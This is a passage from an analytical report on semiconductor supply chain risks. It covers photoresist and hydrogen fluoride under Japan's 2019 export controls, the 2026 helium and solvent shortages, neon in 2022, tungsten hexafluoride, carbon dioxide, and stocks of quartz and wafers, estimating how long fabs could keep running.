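For EUV resist, Samsung turned to RMQC, a joint venture in Belgium between the Japanese resist maker JSR and the research institute imec. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls raised the value of Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium by 948% in the third quarter of 2019. Most of that increase came from a higher price per kilogram. Photoresist from Belgium had cost about $5.50 a kilogram in 2018, while EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400. Korea had therefore probably begun buying a different product.

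Makioka and Zhang describe this as successful substitution away from Japan. Kim disagrees, because Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, which suggests that some of it was Japanese resist shipped through Belgium. Kim's interpretation seems better, because even if RMQC made all the resist in Belgium, JSR was still a partner in the supply, and the Japanese government let it continue. Korea avoided the paperwork but still depended on a Japanese company for EUV resist.

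Samsung reportedly bought enough resist from Belgium to last six to ten months. If high-end resist keeps for only three to six months, Samsung must have taken delivery in stages or found that this resist kept longer.

### Whether Korean chip output fell

In October 2019, 100 days after the controls began, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had suffered no production setbacks. Export data are harder to interpret. Makioka and Zhang found that Korea's chip exports fell in quantity relative to its other exports in the fourth quarter of 2019, but their unit price did not.

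The timing of that drop would fit a shortage. Fabs with one to two months of stock would have run out in August or September, and after eight weeks of packaging and testing, their exports would have dropped in October or November.

However, the memory market was already in a slump. Korean chip exports had been falling year on year since December 2018, seven months before the controls. Makioka and Zhang, who call their result inconclusive, cite figures from the research firm Gartner showing that worldwide chip revenue fell 11.9% in 2019. SK Hynix had also announced in July that it would start at least 15% fewer flash memory wafers than in 2018 and reduce its DRAM capacity from the fourth quarter because of weak demand. Given their timing, these planned cuts could explain at least part of the fall in exports.

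Either company would have struggled to hide a shortage severe enough to stop production. The controls may have reduced Korea's output slightly, but any loss was too small to separate from the effects of the slump.

Makioka and Zhang also found that Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands were 98.6% lower in the third quarter of 2019 than they would otherwise have been. They suggest that chipmakers postponed buying machines because they lacked the chemicals to run them. This seems doubtful, because memory makers were already cutting their investment, and a few expensive machines can cause large swings in quarterly figures. Korean exports of such equipment to China rose about eightfold, which Makioka and Zhang interpret as a sign that production was moving there. But Samsung was already building a second memory fab in Xi'an, which would have needed equipment anyway.

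### Why the fabs kept running

For photoresist, the main reason is that supply never stopped. Imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan did collapse. With a 92% shortfall and no substitute, fabs holding one to two months of stock would have run out between early August and early September.

The chipmakers were still running in October because they had stretched their stock and found other suppliers. According to ETNews, they used as little hydrogen fluoride as possible and reused some of it. By mid-August, Samsung was working with the Korean companies Soulbrain and ENF Technology to bring hydrogen fluoride from China and Taiwan into parts of its process. SK Hynix turned to another Korean company, RAM Technology. Soulbrain was finishing a new plant and expected customers to use its product at full scale from the end of November.

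The companies had expected trouble with Japan since late 2018 and had prepared alternatives, and the Korean government sped up the permits for Soulbrain's plant. A surprise ban on the same chemical might have caused much more damage. The slump also helped, because a fab that starts fewer wafers uses less acid, so its stock lasts longer.

Kim's figures imply that Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride fell by about half over the 18 months, since imports from China also shrank. Korean producers probably filled much of the gap. Makioka and Zhang report that investment by four major Korean makers of chip chemicals roughly tripled from 2019 to 2020. However, they found little change in total hydrogen fluoride imports relative to imports of other products.

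In December 2019, Japan allowed companies to apply for three-year licenses covering many photoresist shipments (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). The controls on the other two chemicals lasted until 2023.

### What a full ban would have tested

Trade figures are a poor guide to the supply of the purest materials, because customs categories combine them with cheaper grades that a fab can't use instead. Japan supplied 43% of Korea's hydrogen fluoride before the controls, but its share of the grade that advanced fabs use was probably much higher. In 2018, Korea paid about the same average price per kilogram for Japanese and Chinese hydrogen fluoride, which suggests that the category included a lot of ordinary acid from both countries.

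The Korean case is therefore good evidence that fabs can cope with slow licensing and can replace hydrogen fluoride within weeks if other suppliers are nearly ready. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a ban on EUV resist, because Samsung had only just begun to use EUV in production in 2019, so even a complete loss of this resist would have stopped only a small part of its output.

The same loss would be far more serious now that leading processors and much advanced memory depend on EUV. Japan supplies about 95% of the world's EUV resist, according to a 2025 TrendForce article. If a fab had two months of stock and needed a year to qualify a replacement, it would lose ten months of production on the affected lines, even if another supplier had a suitable resist ready to test. If a supplier had to develop the resist first, the stoppage could last years.

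### Supply and prices in 2026

The war in the Middle East threatened the supply of photoresist in 2026 because photoresist solvents are made from oil. Refineries produce naphtha, which chemical plants break down into propylene. The propylene is turned into propylene oxide and then into the solvents PGME and PGMEA. Japan gets more than 40% of its naphtha from the Middle East, and four Japanese companies held about 76% of the world photoresist market in 2023, according to the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES.

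By April, the large Japanese resist makers had warned, or were preparing to warn, Samsung and SK Hynix about their raw material supplies. According to TrendForce's article on the shortage, they might buy solvent from Korea or China, but this would require the one-year requalification. The article also cited an estimate that safety stocks and some American supplies could support chip output for about six months.

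If resist production had fallen by 40%, two months of stock would have lasted five months, until about August. The real shortfall was probably much smaller, because photoresist uses a tiny part of the world's naphtha and chipmakers can pay far more for it than plastic bag makers can. Governments also intervened. From April 15, Korea banned the hoarding of seven basic chemicals made from naphtha, according to Asia Business Daily, although production of PGME and PGMEA was still disrupted.

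By mid-June, materials suppliers were rebuilding stocks that the war had depleted and trying to recover their extra costs from Samsung and SK Hynix (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock*). On July 1, almost four months after naphtha shipments had fallen sharply, *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) reported that higher costs were spreading but that chipmaking did not yet face a direct shortage. If deliveries had stopped completely, fabs with only several weeks of stock would have run out by then, so suppliers must have kept up most deliveries.

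The evidence that prices rose is much clearer than the evidence that output fell. DIGITIMES reported later in March that propylene oxide prices had risen more than 40% since early that month, and suppliers planned to raise the price of thinner by about 20% from April. In July, *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Formosa Plastics had raised its prices for hydrofluoric acid and isopropyl alcohol. Demand from chip packaging was also pushing prices up. Formosa was expected to add capacity for making chip chemicals in the second half of the year, and possibly more in 2027.

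Hydrofluoric acid also depends on sulfuric acid, which producers react with the mineral fluorspar to make hydrogen fluoride. Much of the world's sulfur is a by-product of oil and gas processing, so the war affected this supply chain too. Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post based on trade reports, links the higher costs to disrupted sulfur supplies and a Chinese ban on sulfuric acid exports. According to the post, these costs alone are unlikely to move memory prices, since hydrofluoric acid is a small part of the cost of a chip. A physical shortage could disrupt production, but the reports describe rising prices, not idle fabs.

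Customers now have to order earlier. Qnity, a former DuPont business that sells polishing pads, slurries and other chip materials, said in mid-2026 that order windows had stretched to six months (Wang, 2026, *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months*). On December 1, Eastmoney relayed a report that JSR's lead time for photoresist had grown from about three months to four and might grow again in 2027 (Eastmoney, 2026, *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月*).

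A longer lead time does not reduce output if the fab starts ordering early enough. If the lead time rose from three months to four and a fab still ordered three months ahead, its next delivery would arrive a month late and it would use up a month of stock. A fab that held two months of stock could keep running, but it would have only half its usual stock left to cover a second delay.

Japanese resist makers are also building plants closer to their customers. JSR is building one in Taiwan to supply TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo plans to open a Korean plant in 2030 that will triple or quadruple its capacity there, TrendForce reported. These plants should reduce the risk from shipping delays, but they will help less with a shortage of raw materials or an order from the Japanese government if key ingredients still come from Japan.

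### What a Japanese ban would do to Chinese fabs

China is more exposed to a deliberate cut than Korea was. Its fabs rely almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for the ArF resist used in 7- to 65-nanometer chips. In late 2025, rumors spread that Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had stopped shipping ArF resist to some Chinese fabs. The Japanese government had announced no ban. Industry sources told the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that the rumors might have started when Shin-Etsu limited deliveries to smaller Chinese customers because it was short of capacity for KrF resist.

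A year later, on December 2, 2026, the Chinese investor site CFi.CN wrote in *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026) that Japanese companies were supplying less high-end resist to China and charging more for it. The article promotes investment in Chinese resist makers, and emphasizing the threat helps make that case. Strong demand elsewhere could also reduce supply to China and raise prices without any political decision.

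SMM's *High end photoresist is urgent again* reports that Chinese fabs ran short of KrF resist after an earthquake damaged one of Shin-Etsu's production lines. TrendForce's 2025 article says a temporary pause by Shin-Etsu in 2021 reportedly reduced SMIC's efficiency by about 20%. It doesn't explain how efficiency was measured, so the figure is at best a rough sign that SMIC lost some output but kept running.

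China aims to make 40% of the photoresist it uses, counting all types, by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024. It already makes more than 20% of the older resists that fabs use for power chips and LEDs, according to TrendForce, but less than 1% of its ArF resist, according to CFi.CN. CFi.CN also says China has no domestic supply of EUV resist, though this matters less because China has no EUV scanners in production.

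If Japan stopped all ArF resist exports to China, Chinese fabs could buy little of it elsewhere. They hold one to two months of stock, so they would have to stop printing most advanced wafers within that time, and the supply of finished chips would fall about two months later. Even fabs that had stockpiled as much as the resist's shelf life allows would probably run out within six months. A ban on servicing scanners would probably take two or three years to have a comparable effect. Older fabs could keep making many of their products with Chinese resist, though they would still lack most of the KrF resist they need.

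## Helium, neon and other process gases

The war that made photoresist solvents scarce in 2026 also cut off about 30% of the world's helium. No fab is known to have stopped for lack of helium, although several analysts expected chip production to fall. The loss of helium had looked more dangerous than the solvent shortage because fabs have no good substitute for helium, and liquid helium keeps for only weeks.

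### What helium does in a fab

The plasma in an etching machine heats the wafer, which sits on a cooled plate. Very little heat would cross the tiny gap between the two in a vacuum, so the machine fills the gap with helium, which conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and eight times as well as argon. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better than helium but is flammable.

Temperature changes the shape of the features that plasma etches into a wafer. In Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*, consultant Mike Corbett explains that a fab can't etch one wafer at 100°C and the next at 150°C and expect them to match. Some wafers go through hundreds of etching steps.

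Fabs also use helium to flush out toxic residue after cleaning, to carry reactive gases into deposition chambers, and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Surya Iyer, president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40% to 50% of a fab's machines use helium, according to 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. He says the whole fab would have to stop without helium.

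### Why liquid helium doesn't keep

Gas companies ship helium as a liquid because a liter expands to about 740 liters of gas. A standard container holds about 41,000 liters at −269°C, behind vacuum insulation and a layer of liquid nitrogen. Some heat still gets in, so the helium boils and the pressure rises until a safety valve lets gas escape. Linde Engineering's *Helium Solutions* gives a holding time of more than 48 days for one of its containers, while the company's article *Icy Travels* mentions a guarantee of up to 40 days. After the holding time ends, the container gradually loses helium.

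At the end of the voyage, a gas company transfers the helium to smaller tanks, or warms it and compresses it into cylinders. The container then goes back to a helium plant. If it has warmed up on the way, workers must cool it again before refilling it.

The industry has only about 2,000 of these containers. World production would fill roughly 6,000 containers a year, so if all helium traveled this way, each container would make three round trips a year, each taking about four months. Longer routes therefore reduce supply even if no helium is lost. If the average round trip grew from 16 weeks to 20, the same containers would deliver 20% less helium a year.

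Helium keeps much longer as a compressed gas than as a liquid. Lita Shon-Roy, who heads the materials advisory firm TECHCET, told Scientific American that the gas leaks at 0.1% to 1% a month. But at 200 times atmospheric pressure, it takes up about four times as much space as the liquid and needs heavy steel vessels. Some suppliers store helium in underground caverns. Boil-off limits how long a fab can keep liquid helium, but a fab or supplier willing to pay for the space can keep a larger reserve as gas.

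### How recycling works

Used helium leaves a machine through its vacuum pumps, mixed with nitrogen and other gases. A recycling system collects this exhaust, removes the corrosive gases, separates out the helium, and purifies and compresses it for reuse. Recycling is easiest where the helium has stayed fairly clean.

Sources disagree about how much helium fabs recycle. Corbett says chipmakers don't recycle it because it has always been cheap enough to release into the air. But TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026) cites a recovery rate of 80–90% at TSMC's leading fabs. TrendForce's *Under Qatar’s Shadow* (2026) reports that Samsung has recycled helium on some production lines since April 2025.

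Corbett's description may fit most fabs, but it can't fit all of them. TSMC's 80–90% could be the share it recovers of the helium that enters its recycling system, rather than of all the helium it uses. Samsung expects its system to cut total helium use by only 18.6% even if every line has it, which suggests that much of the helium is hard to capture.

Samsung's first installations save about 4.7 tons a year, slightly less than one full shipping container.

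### How the shortage unfolded

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and within days Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. On March 2, Iranian drones and missiles struck Ras Laffan, the Qatari industrial complex that produced about a third of the world's helium, according to Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*. QatarEnergy, the state energy company, declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from deliveries it can't make. It later said that attacks had damaged 17% of its capacity to export liquefied natural gas and that full recovery would take three to five years.

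The helium loss was much larger than 17% because Qatar gets most of its helium from the waste gas of its LNG plants. When tankers can't leave, the storage tanks fill up and the LNG plants stop, which also stops helium production. Recovery therefore depends on safe shipping as well as repairs.

About 200 helium containers were stuck near the strait, according to *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Even if all were full, they held less than two weeks of world production. Losing the containers probably mattered more than losing the helium in them, since they made up a tenth of the world's fleet. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated that supply would remain disrupted for at least two months even if the strait reopened immediately.

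Kara also claims that carriers took helium around the Cape of Good Hope and that much of it boiled off on the way. This can't explain the loss of Qatari supply, because ships from Qatar must pass through Hormuz to reach the Cape. But helium in the stranded containers would have begun to escape by about late April.

The shortage continued despite several signs of recovery. Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in early April, but Russia restricted its helium exports the same month. In June, an empty LNG tanker entered the Gulf to load in Qatar for the first time since the war began (gCaptain, *Qatar Brings Empty LNG Ship Back for First Time Since War Began*, 2026). On July 7, a Qatari tanker was attacked in the Strait of Hormuz, and Qatar sent no more LNG through the strait until the end of the month (The National, *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker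 attack*, 2026). China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026).

Ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG pass through the Strait of Hormuz in August, but traffic picked up in September (MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026)). LNG tankers don't carry helium containers, so their movements are only an indirect sign of recovery in helium supply. By October, Qatar had restarted some helium production, but shipments through the strait were still far below their prewar level. Later that month, the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. St. John described Qatari exports as still severely curtailed (*U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026)).

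Helium cost about $500 per thousand cubic feet before the war. Spot prices had risen by 40% to 100% by early April, and by October they had tripled, according to Richard Brook, a former executive at the gas company Air Liquide. The Chinese report that quoted Brook gave a trading range of $600 to $1,200, less than three times the prewar price. Much of the helium trade is under long-term contracts, so spot prices come from relatively few sales and can vary widely between buyers.

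### How much helium the chipmakers had

Published estimates of the chipmakers' stocks ranged from about a month to six months.

| Whose stock | Reported cover | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers in general | About six weeks | Brook |
| East Asian fabs | 60 to 90 days | Kara |
| TSMC | More than two months | Taiwanese press |
| Winbond (Taiwan) | Three to six months | The company, for critical gases and materials in general |
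| Samsung and SK Hynix | About six months | Korean press |
| South Korea | About four months, as of April | Government officials |
| Japan | Until early May, as of April | Industry ministry |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Brook was describing the physical limit on how much liquid helium a chipmaker can keep before it warms up. The Korean government was counting what the country had secured, which may include compressed gas, suppliers' stocks and purchases still on their way. The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix said they could withstand several months of disruption, though they may have assumed that some deliveries would continue.

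Dependence on Qatar also varied by country. South Korea got 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, and Japan about 37%. Estimates for Taiwan conflict: TrendForce cited a figure of about 30%, but *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) put Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. The higher figure seems more plausible for helium, because the New York Times reported that most of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar.

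These differences in stock could change the date a fab runs out by months. If a Korean fab lost 65% of its deliveries from March 2 and found no replacement, six weeks of stock would last about nine weeks (six divided by 0.65), until early May. Four months of stock would last until early September, and six months until early December. Shipments already at sea would make each date a few weeks later.

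Kara wrote in June that the 60-to-90-day stocks were almost gone by late May. That would be right if fabs had received no helium since early March. A fab that lost 65% of its supply would have taken about 90 to 140 days to use up the same stock, even without new suppliers.

### Forecasts and results

Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock* was among the more alarming early headlines. Fitch Ratings said more cautiously on March 17 that chipmakers might have to choose which products to make if the shortage outlasted their stocks (bne IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). In June, Kara predicted that chipmakers would have to make such choices within 90 days and that waits for low-priority consumer chips would probably exceed a year in the third quarter.

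TechInsights, a chip research firm, made the opposite forecast. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect*, compared chip sales after nine earlier disasters with their five-year average and found that sales had not fallen, even after a disaster that destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. Hutcheson concluded that the helium shortage would probably have little effect on chip sales because the industry's supply managers are very good at solving such problems.

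The results have been much closer to Hutcheson's forecast. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported on July 31 that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions. In early November, chemistry professor Sophia Hayes had not heard of any plant closures, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Hayes might not have heard about a fab that slowed down without announcing it, but a long stoppage at Samsung or TSMC would have been hard to hide.

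Hutcheson's forecast turned out better than the evidence for it. The evidence covered only nine disasters and relied on sales, which can hold up while output falls if prices rise or companies sell chips from stock. Hutcheson also compared sales with an average centered on each month. Because that average included later sales, a long slump would have lowered it, making the slump look smaller.

On May 14, ten weeks after the shortage began, Hutcheson (2026) said in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* that the forecast was holding. That was too early to tell from sales, because a fab with only six weeks of helium and no deliveries would have kept supplying chips for about 14 weeks. The reports from July and November are better evidence because they came 22 and 36 weeks after the attack on Ras Laffan.

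Costs did rise. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. Polar said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Consumer electronics makers also had trouble getting memory chips in 2026, much as Kara predicted, but that shortage began before the war, when memory makers moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips.

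### Why the fabs kept running

The most important reason is probably that the world lost only part of its helium supply and fabs could outbid other users for the rest. Kornbluth estimated that the market had a surplus of about 15% before the war, so a 30% loss left it about 15% short. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) puts chipmaking at 10% to 15% of helium demand, while Kara puts it at 24%. Other users would have had to cut their use by 17% to 20% for fabs to get all the helium they wanted.

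Fabs could easily afford higher helium prices. Helium is less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, so tripling its price would raise that cost by less than 2%. Party balloon sellers can't absorb such an increase as easily. Gas companies also favor important customers when they ration supplies, and Kornbluth expected hospitals and chipmakers to receive most of the helium they needed, while balloon sellers might get none.

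American helium replaced much of what Asia had bought from Qatar. By early April, Linde and Air Products, which get most of their helium from the United States, had signed additional long-term contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix. By mid-July, customs data showed that the United States was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). By October, American helium exports had risen 70% since the start of the war.

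Qualifying a new helium supplier usually takes months, according to Scientific American. Samsung and SK Hynix could switch faster because they already had American sources. Intel and Micron were even better placed because both bought most of their helium in the United States before the war.

Stocks gave gas companies time to find and redirect containers, and may also have been covering part of the shortfall. A fab with six weeks of stock and a 15% shortfall could run for 40 weeks, from March 2 to early December. So the lack of stoppages so far doesn't prove that fabs have replaced all the missing helium. The surge in American exports suggests that they replaced most of it, but a fab that has been slowly drawing down its stock could still run short.

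Recycling probably made the least difference at the Korean chipmakers. Samsung's existing system saves far too little helium to replace what it lost from Qatar, although cutting use by 18.6% across all its lines would have more than covered a 15% shortfall. TSMC recycles more, but it already did so before the war. Its recycling reduces how much helium it has to buy, which makes replacement easier, but doesn't change the share of its purchases that came from Qatar.

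Asian fabs now depend more on the United States for helium. American suppliers have been drawing on underground reserves, so part of the extra supply can't continue indefinitely. The US government can't add much from storage because it finished selling its helium reserve to the gas company Messer in 2024.

### Neon in 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped within weeks of the invasion. Much of their raw neon came from Russian steelworks, which separate large amounts of air to get oxygen for their furnaces.

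The lasers in DUV scanners need regular refills of their neon mixture, because its fluorine runs out and impurities build up. EUV light sources don't need neon, but every advanced fab also has DUV scanners.

Estimates of chipmakers' neon stocks ranged from a few weeks to several months. With half of the supply gone, a two-month stock would have lasted four months. Neon's price in China rose more than tenfold between late 2021 and mid-2022, then fell back over the following year.

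No major chipmaker announced a production cut for lack of neon. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had already raised neon prices several-fold. Laser makers responded by designing systems that needed less fresh gas or recycled it, and some large buyers found suppliers outside Ukraine. During the 2022 shortage, Chinese producers increased their output and South Korea developed its own supply. By October, SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from Korean producers. Demand for memory chips also fell sharply in the second half of the year, which reduced the need for laser gas.

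Fabs can cope with a loss of neon more easily than a loss of helium. Neon keeps for years in pressurized cylinders, and any country with large air separation plants can produce it by investing in the equipment. Helium comes mainly from a few natural gas fields, so a new helium plant needs a suitable field as well as money. Therefore, although the neon shortage removed a larger share of world supply, it is only limited evidence that fabs could survive a worse helium shortage.

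### Tungsten hexafluoride

Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride to deposit tungsten, the metal that fills many of the vertical connections in a chip. Flash memory needs a lot of the gas. A 200-layer design takes about 200 deposition cycles per wafer, according to 赵 (2026) in *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%*.

Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make about a quarter of the world's tungsten hexafluoride, and they import nearly all their tungsten from China. After China tightened its export controls, it sent Japan no high-purity tungsten powder for three months. The average price of Chinese exports of the gas tripled in April 2026 to about $150 a kilogram, but this was only 28% higher than a year earlier, so much of the jump reversed an earlier fall.

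In June, 赵 and others reported that both Japanese companies would permanently stop making tungsten hexafluoride in July. 虎嗅网's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026) traced this claim to a Korean report, exaggerated by other media, that the companies were preparing to reduce output. Kanto Denka told investors on June 8 that it could still get tungsten, including recycled material and supplies from other countries, and did not expect to stop production.

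Losing the Japanese supply would still be serious, because building and qualifying new capacity takes 18 to 24 months. If every fab lost a quarter of its deliveries for that long, each would need four and a half to six months of stock to avoid losing output. Chinese producers could shorten the gap, since some already supply TSMC and Micron. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in only a few places so far.

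Industry stocks of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) were low in June (Liang, 2026, *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*). By September, new memory fabs were increasing demand and tungsten prices were rising sharply (Liu, 2026, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*). The clear effect so far is higher prices. Because the shortage may last into 2027, it could still reduce chip output, especially of flash memory.

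### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is a less obvious risk because it is common. Fabs use a very pure grade of it to wash residue and particles out of deep, narrow structures. Suppliers purify it from the waste gas of refineries and petrochemical plants, so supply falls when these plants slow down. That happened in South Korea in 2026, when the war made crude oil deliveries uncertain.

Korean chipmakers and their gas suppliers normally hold about two weeks of carbon dioxide each. By late June, their combined stock had fallen below one month, according to TrendForce's *Korea’s High-Purity CO₂ Inventory Reportedly Falls Below One Month* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix were still producing at a steady pace on July 1 (Mujtaba, *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply*, 2026).

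In a carbon dioxide shortage, chipmakers could probably get enough by outbidding shipyards and drink makers, as long as suppliers had the equipment to purify the gas. In May 2022, a Korean industry group expected maintenance at petrochemical plants to cut the country's production of all grades to about 15,400 tons in June, some 80% below capacity, Asia Business Daily reported. Even that would be about six times the 2,400 to 2,700 tons a month that Samsung and SK Hynix now use between them.

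### If deliveries stopped completely

Losing nitrogen could stop a fab sooner than losing any of the other gases. Fabs use huge volumes of it to keep air and moisture away from wafers and to purge machines, and their backup tanks typically hold only enough for hours or a few days. A nearby plant usually makes the nitrogen from air, so a power failure or an accident at the plant could cut off the supply, but a foreign war or export ban couldn't do so directly.

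| Gas | How long a fab could run after a complete cut | What could cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Hours to a few days | Failure of the local plant or its power supply |
| Carbon dioxide | Two to four weeks | Shutdown of most nearby refineries and petrochemical plants |
| Helium | About six weeks, or up to six months with large reserves | Loss of American exports as well as Qatari ones |
| Neon | Weeks to several months | Loss of several producing countries at once |
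| Tungsten hexafluoride | Uncertain; probably weeks to a few months | A Chinese ban on both tungsten and the finished gas |

Carbon dioxide would run out first among the gases delivered to fabs, but most countries with fabs can produce more of it or import it. Helium is the greater danger. If the United States stopped exporting it while Qatar's shipments were still restricted, Asian fabs would lose most of their supply, and paying more would not help much because little would be left to buy. A fab with two months of stock that lost 80% of its deliveries would have to cut production after about ten weeks, and its customers would start receiving fewer chips roughly two months later.

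## Silicon wafers, quartz and mineral raw materials

Sealed silicon wafers and metal ingots can be stored for months or years, while liquid helium lasts for weeks. Solid inputs also tend to pass through several companies on the way to a fab. Each company holds some stock, so a mine closure could take most of a year to affect the fab.

### Why solids are easier to stock

Blank wafers ship in sealed boxes of 25. Their surfaces slowly pick up moisture and contamination, but a wafer maker can clean wafers stored too long. Metal targets for deposition machines keep for years, as do gallium and germanium.

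Wafers are also cheap to stockpile. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week needs 80,000 in stock to cover eight weeks of production. At roughly $100 each, they cost about $8 million, a small fraction of the price of one EUV scanner, and their 3,200 boxes fit in a modest warehouse.

However, a fab's wafer stock has to match its products. Wafers differ in diameter, flatness and electrical properties, and some have an extra layer of silicon grown on top. A fab that runs out of wafers for its newest process can't replace them with wafers made for an old one.

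### From a quartz mine to a fab

Wafer production depends on quartz because wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles, which are bowls made by fusing very pure quartz sand. They fill a crucible with purified silicon, melt it at more than 1,400°C, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull out a single large crystal. The melt dissolves a little of the crucible, so impurities in the quartz would end up in the silicon. Crucibles also wear out after one or a few crystals.

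Growing a crystal takes several days. Workers then cut it into slices, which they grind, polish, clean and inspect. The whole process takes weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011).

Companies rarely publish how much stock they hold at each stage, so the table uses assumed values to show what would happen if all the world's quartz mines closed permanently. Crystal growing and wafer polishing have separate rows, although the same company usually does both.

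| Stage | Stock when the mines close | Time to make the product | When output stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz producer | 4 weeks of purified sand | Already made | Week 4 |
| Crucible maker | 8 weeks of sand | 2 weeks | Week 14 |
| Crystal grower | 6 weeks of crucibles | 1 week | Week 21 |
| Wafer maker | 2 weeks of crystals | 4 weeks | Week 27 |
| Fab | 8 weeks of blank wafers | 12 weeks | Wafer starts in week 35, finished wafers in week 47 |
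| Packaging and test | None | 8 weeks | Week 55 |

The supply chain holds 28 weeks of stock and takes seven weeks to turn sand into wafers, so the fab starts its last wafer 35 weeks after the mines close. Customers receive the last chips 20 weeks later, more than a year after the closure.

If only a fraction f of the quartz supply is missing, wafer starts fall after 28/f + 7 weeks, because the stocks last longer but the processing time doesn't change. At a 50% shortfall, the fab can start wafers at the normal rate for 63 weeks.

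This calculation assumes that companies keep selling as usual. A crucible maker that expects a long shortage might save its sand for its best customers, leaving other crystal growers short early. Crystal growers also need purified silicon, which comes through a separate supply chain. If both chains fail, the delay depends on which input runs out first.

Stocks also take time to recover. If a quartz producer loses two weeks of output and can then run 10% above normal, it needs 20 weeks to make up the loss. During that time, the supply chain would have less stock to cover a second accident.

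### Spruce Pine and Hurricane Helene

In 2024, Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, at the start of the wafer supply chain. The town supplies up to 90% of the world's ultra-pure quartz, according to Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies*. Russia, Brazil, India and China have other sources, but none match Spruce Pine's combination of purity, volume and accessibility. According to the article, a disruption there could have "ripple effects on a global scale".

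Both of the town's producers, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work on September 26 as Hurricane Helene approached, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024). The storm cut power and phone service and closed roads and railways. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reported that Sibelco had found only minor damage at its mines and that its finished stock was intact.

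Sibelco restarted production and shipments on October 10, two weeks after the closure, and began returning to full capacity. The Quartz Corp took longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*, many people had expected little effect on the industry because most chipmakers and their suppliers had enough wafers or silicon crystals to get through a disruption.

They seem to have been right. No fab is known to have cut production for lack of quartz. Wafer sales also kept growing. The chairman of SUMCO, the world's second-largest wafer maker, later put 2025 growth at 9% for 300-millimeter wafers, the size that advanced fabs use.

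But Sibelco's two-week closure was much too short to test whether the chip industry can do without Spruce Pine. With the assumed stocks, a 90% cut would have had to last 31 weeks before any fab lost wafer starts. Even with half as much stock at every stage, it would have had to last almost 16 weeks.

In a longer closure, chipmakers would also have competed for quartz sand with solar panel makers, which use many quartz crucibles. Chip wafers sell for far more than solar wafers, so chip wafer makers could probably have outbid the solar industry, but this would have helped only where the remaining sand was pure enough for chips.

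### The Japanese earthquake of 2011

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, disrupted the supply chain closer to the fabs and for longer. It stopped Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant, which made about 20% of the world's silicon wafers, and a plant in Utsunomiya owned by the American company MEMC. Together they made 25% of world supply, according to a release from the research firm iSuppli that appears in *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* (Cuya, 2011). DIGITIMES put Shirakawa's share at about 22% of world demand in 2010.

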